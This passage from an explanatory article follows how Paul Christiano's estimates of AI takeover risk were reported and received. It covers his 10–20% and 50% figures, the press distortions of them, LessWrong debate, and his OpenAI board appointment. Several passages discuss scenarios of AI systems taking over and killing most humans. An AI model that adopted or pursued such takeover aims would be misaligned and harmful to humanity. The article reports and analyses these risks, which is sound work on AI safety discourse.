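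The two one-year figures are easier to compare, because both cover the next twelve months and the same kind of event, and both allow for some caution by developers. The September figure was 4%, and in November Christiano said "more like" 10% than 1%. By ratio, 4% already fits that description, since 4 is four times 1 and 10 is only two and a half times 4. Even a real move from 4% to 10% would change the odds less than his example of saying 33% one day and 66% another.

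His other remarks make it more likely that his estimate really rose. In Toronto he called the past three to six months extremely alarming, and he told Patel that the risk had gone from hypothetical, at some point in the future, to severe over the next 6–12 months. His reasons included the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Much of that evidence was new since September. His estimate probably went up that autumn, but the two figures are too vague to show by how much.

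## How the interview was reported and received

Most people who heard about the interview heard only one of Christiano's estimates, depending on the source. Bankless gave its readers the 10–20% figure. Several of the news sites that covered the story in early May reported the 50% figure instead, and it has been associated with him ever since.

### The crypto audience

In the newsletter announcing the episode, Hoffman wrote that Christiano's answer "wasn't too optimistic". He called odds of 10–20% "low(ish)" but noted that the fate of the species was at stake. He did not mention the 50-50 figure.

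Hoffman appealed to crypto people partly by warning that AI was coming "for our blockchains", which he didn't explain. He said more about coordination, the show's old theme, and told readers that the alignment problem was what they had been training for. He urged them to "spread the word", but the only action step at the bottom of the piece was to become a paying subscriber and watch the interview. Hoffman also cited a call for a six-month pause on all AI development, but the pause proposed in the open letter he meant covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

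The episode's collectible had a gentler sales pitch, about calming the hosts' fears, but its artwork was based on Christiano's sentence about the most likely way we die. The OpenSea (2023) marketplace page lists 24 items, with 10% of the proceeds promised to Bankless DAO, a crypto community group. The same share of the proceeds from the Yudkowsky collectible had gone to MIRI.

Reactions from the crypto world are hard to find. Bankless's pages for the newsletter and the episode both show "No Responses", though listeners may have talked elsewhere. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* reproduced one early reaction in 2024. On 25 April 2023, the day after the general release, Liron Shapira, who now hosts the podcast Doom Debates, posted that the inventor of RLHF saw a 50% chance of doom once AI reached human level. He asked whether we should keep training smarter systems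 "or no". It is not known whether many listeners took up Hoffman's call to spread the word.

### The headlines of May 2023

General press coverage began nine days after the free release, in the week when news broke that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had left Google and was warning about the technology. Business Insider published *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in 'doom'* (2023) on 3 May. TechRadar based its story on that report and also led with 50%. Bove, writing for Fortune on the same day, led with 10–20%. Al-Sibai's Futurism article, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, used only the top of that range.

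All four articles gave both figures below the headline, but they differed in what else they included from the interview.

| Report | Headline | Missing from the article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business Insider | 50%, "doom" | How a takeover might happen; any skeptic |
| Bove, Fortune | 10–20%, takeover with many or most dead | His disagreement with Yudkowsky about speed |
| TechRadar | 50%, "doom for humanity" | How a takeover might happen; any named skeptic |
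| Al-Sibai, Futurism | 20%, "AI Apocalypse" | Any skeptic |

Business Insider had one of the more misleading headlines but much the best set of quotations. Of the four, only it printed the remark that connects the two figures. Christiano said he imagined a period of accelerating change, and that on this view "a lot of things may feel like AI problems" because they happen so soon after people build AI. He then gave the 50-50 figure, which he introduced with "overall". When the remarks are read in that order, the higher figure includes other disasters that a rapid transition might bring, which is how he broke it down in writing.

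Bove reversed the order, putting the 50-50 first and the 10–20% straight after it, so in Fortune the second number looks like a correction or contradiction of the first. Al-Sibai kept the remark about accelerating change but cut the one about AI problems, then wrote that all bets were off once AI passed "the human sentience threshold". Christiano had said "human level", which is about what a system can do, whereas sentience is about whether it can feel.

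The quotations also differ in small ways. Business Insider quoted Christiano as saying there was "something like" a 10–20% chance of takeover with "many [or] most humans dead". Bove dropped "something like" and printed "many, most humans dead", which could mean that Christiano was correcting "many" to "most" rather than offering two possibilities, as the added "or" implies. Al-Sibai's version matches Business Insider's, including the brackets. TechRadar described the takeover as happening "eventually", a word that appears in none of the quotations.

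Another discrepancy could matter more to anyone interested in takeoff. Business Insider quotes Christiano as expecting "a year's transition" from AI that is a big deal to faster and faster change. "A years transition", meaning one that lasts years, sounds the same and would fit better with the guess he gave Filan in 2021 that takeoff would take years.

Christiano's line that the world's AI systems "would definitely kill us" if they tried was also quoted without the words just before it. In OpenSea's rougher transcription, those words are "you can just look and be like oh ya". He is imagining someone who looks around at a world full of AI and notices how much depends on it. The line sounds more like a prophecy without that context, especially alongside Al-Sibai's paraphrase that everyday AI systems would end up "coalescing to kill us".

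Some of this is ordinary compression, but none of the four reports mentioned the post in which Christiano had explained his numbers six days before the first report appeared, which is a more serious failing. Bove even cited an older question-and-answer session on LessWrong to explain why Christiano had left OpenAI. Business Insider did ask Christiano for comment outside working hours and got no immediate answer.

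The reports also barely cover solutions, which were the hosts' theme for the episode. By Bankless's timestamps, the chapter on the likelihood of death by AI lasts about two minutes, while much of the second hour deals with technical methods, funding, and whether to pause. Only Bove quoted skeptics: the Meta researcher Yann LeCun, who had called a sudden, uncontrollable AI "utterly impossible", and the entrepreneur Perry Metzger, who thought people would probably have time to steer. Both were responding to warnings other than Christiano's, and his own scenario was gradual rather than sudden.

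### The 50% goes to Washington

The figure reappeared in spring 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, made Christiano its head of AI safety. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* carried an excerpt from Ars Technica that quoted him as predicting a "50 percent chance AI development could end in 'doom.'" The quoted words are almost exactly those of Business Insider's headline, which had paraphrased Christiano less than a year earlier.

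SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Christiano answered 50-50 when a podcast asked about the chance of doom. But the hosts had asked about a "full-out Eliezer Yudkowsky doom scenario", for which Business Insider gives his figure as 10–20%. Fudzilla's *US AI Safety Institute hires a doomer to run things* went furthest, rewriting his sentences inside the quotation marks so that he spoke of the most likely way we "kick the bucket".

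The Daily Beast made the most serious mistake by reporting the figure as a 50-50 chance of AI "wiping out humanity". Christiano had put only 20% on more than half of humanity dying, which is still short of extinction. The article also mentioned the prediction while retelling a VentureBeat story about a revolt among NIST staff, which could suggest that the podcast had caused the revolt. VentureBeat's anonymous sources had objected to Christiano's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and feared for the institute's objectivity. He got the job, and although the interview clearly gave his critics a convenient quote, there is little evidence that it changed anyone's decision.

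### What specialists made of it

People in the field already knew Christiano's 10–20% estimate. The blogger Scott Alexander had listed it in March 2023 in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, on Astral Codex Ten. His list ran from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to above 90% for Yudkowsky, with the average person working on alignment at about 30% and Alexander himself at 33%. On that list, Christiano was less worried than most of his colleagues, though newspapers would soon introduce him as a doomer. The numbers weren't all estimates of the same thing, however, and Alexander warned that one was only "somewhat related".

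The 50-50 estimate seems to have been more of a surprise, at least to one reader who put the figure at 80–90% and had thought Christiano's was closer to 20%. That reader also asked what to call the 46%, since "AI risk" is an odd name for a total that includes disasters AI doesn't directly cause. The press had called it "doom".

LessWrong's link post, *Interview with Paul Christiano*, contains only the episode's list of chapters, although readers had transcribed the whole Yudkowsky episode two months earlier. Readers argued about Christiano's numbers mostly under his own post, where he was available to answer.

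In the comments, one reader suggested that Christiano report an average and a typical range for his figures, since his answer changed from day to day. Another was struck that he considered humanity going wrong in other ways, such as driving itself crazy, about as likely as takeover. This reader wondered whether such a neglected problem might be worth working on. Someone who replied doubted it, because the trouble would come later, when people already had a huge amount of superhuman AI labor available.

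A third reader charted how the probabilities overlap, then noticed that the 11% covers only ten years, while the 22% has no time limit. The chart therefore doesn't show that exactly half of takeovers kill most people, even though 11 is half of 22. If another 3% of futures included a later takeover that killed most people, the share would be 14 out of 22, or 64%. The reasoning is correct, but the effect is probably small, because Christiano saw little takeover risk after those ten years.

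The same reader later compared Christiano's numbers with those of Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, who had told Shapira's podcast that he put doom at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. On those figures, at least three-quarters of Buterin's bad futures end in extinction by mid-century. For Christiano the share can't be above 43% (20 divided by 46), and the reader guessed it was under 30%, because the 20% is for most people dying, not extinction, and powerful AI might arrive late. The numbers have only half a significant figure, but the gap is wide enough to survive some rounding. It shows that two people can mean quite different futures by "doom", which the headlines missed.

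### The OpenAI board and the "optimistic counterweight"

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) incorrectly reported that he had joined both boards as a director. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, but critics pointed out that much of the danger could come from training a model and using it internally. Christiano kept his post as a government adviser and agreed to recuse himself in that role from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

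Christiano was still called a doomer when he joined OpenAI's board. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a reprint from TechCrunch, used the label in its headline but quoted his reasons at length. Christiano wrote in his statement that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by behavior it could verify from outside.

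On LessWrong, the appointment started an argument about what Christiano's public role had been. He had added notes on how he communicates, and readers inferred that he had softened the statement because he was now a director. One commenter found this funny, arguing that Christiano had made his career partly by writing in a respectable, never alarming way, which let him serve as an "optimistic counterweight" to people sounding the alarm. Now that rogue AI was on the front pages, the commenter said, he was toning himself down even further. A second commenter didn't think he had played that part to any large extent, at least in public, and found the new statement stark by his standards.

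The first commenter recalled that, for much of the time since 2010, the field's two main thought leaders had been Yudkowsky, who held that alignment was extremely hard, and Christiano, who held that there was a reasonable shot at it. The other side could point to a 2016 essay in which Christiano was already "extremely unhappy" about a significant risk of trouble. Another commenter suggested that the two sides had different audiences in mind, which seems right. Christiano was an optimist compared with Yudkowsky, and the Bankless hosts booked him hoping for an optimist. The wider public mostly came to know him as the man who gave even odds of doom, so for them he was not a counterweight to Yudkowsky.

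Others cared more about what he would be free to say from then on. A researcher who had worked at OpenAI wrote that ties to the company had led safety people, including Christiano and himself, to behave with low integrity. He saw Christiano's appointment as a commitment not to speak honestly about AI companies. Another reader asked about the non-disparagement agreement from Christiano's departure in 2021. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and hadn't discussed it publicly, and said he held no OpenAI equity and had held none when he joined NIST. At least one critic found his explanation pretty reasonable. Defenders thought it sensible for some thoughtful people to give up some of their freedom to speak publicly and argue from inside powerful institutions.

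Two months later he was still speaking openly. Gibbs reported that he told an audience in Toronto that the field had seen roughly what one might expect "shortly before something really bad would happen". On Patel's podcast he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently been inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. According to Constantin, he thought the companies should stop improving their training algorithms "right now" until they fixed their security. He admitted that few people shared this view, and he didn't say where anyone at OpenAI stood on it. These remarks don't show what he would do if the board overruled him on a matter he could not discuss, which was what most worried his critics.
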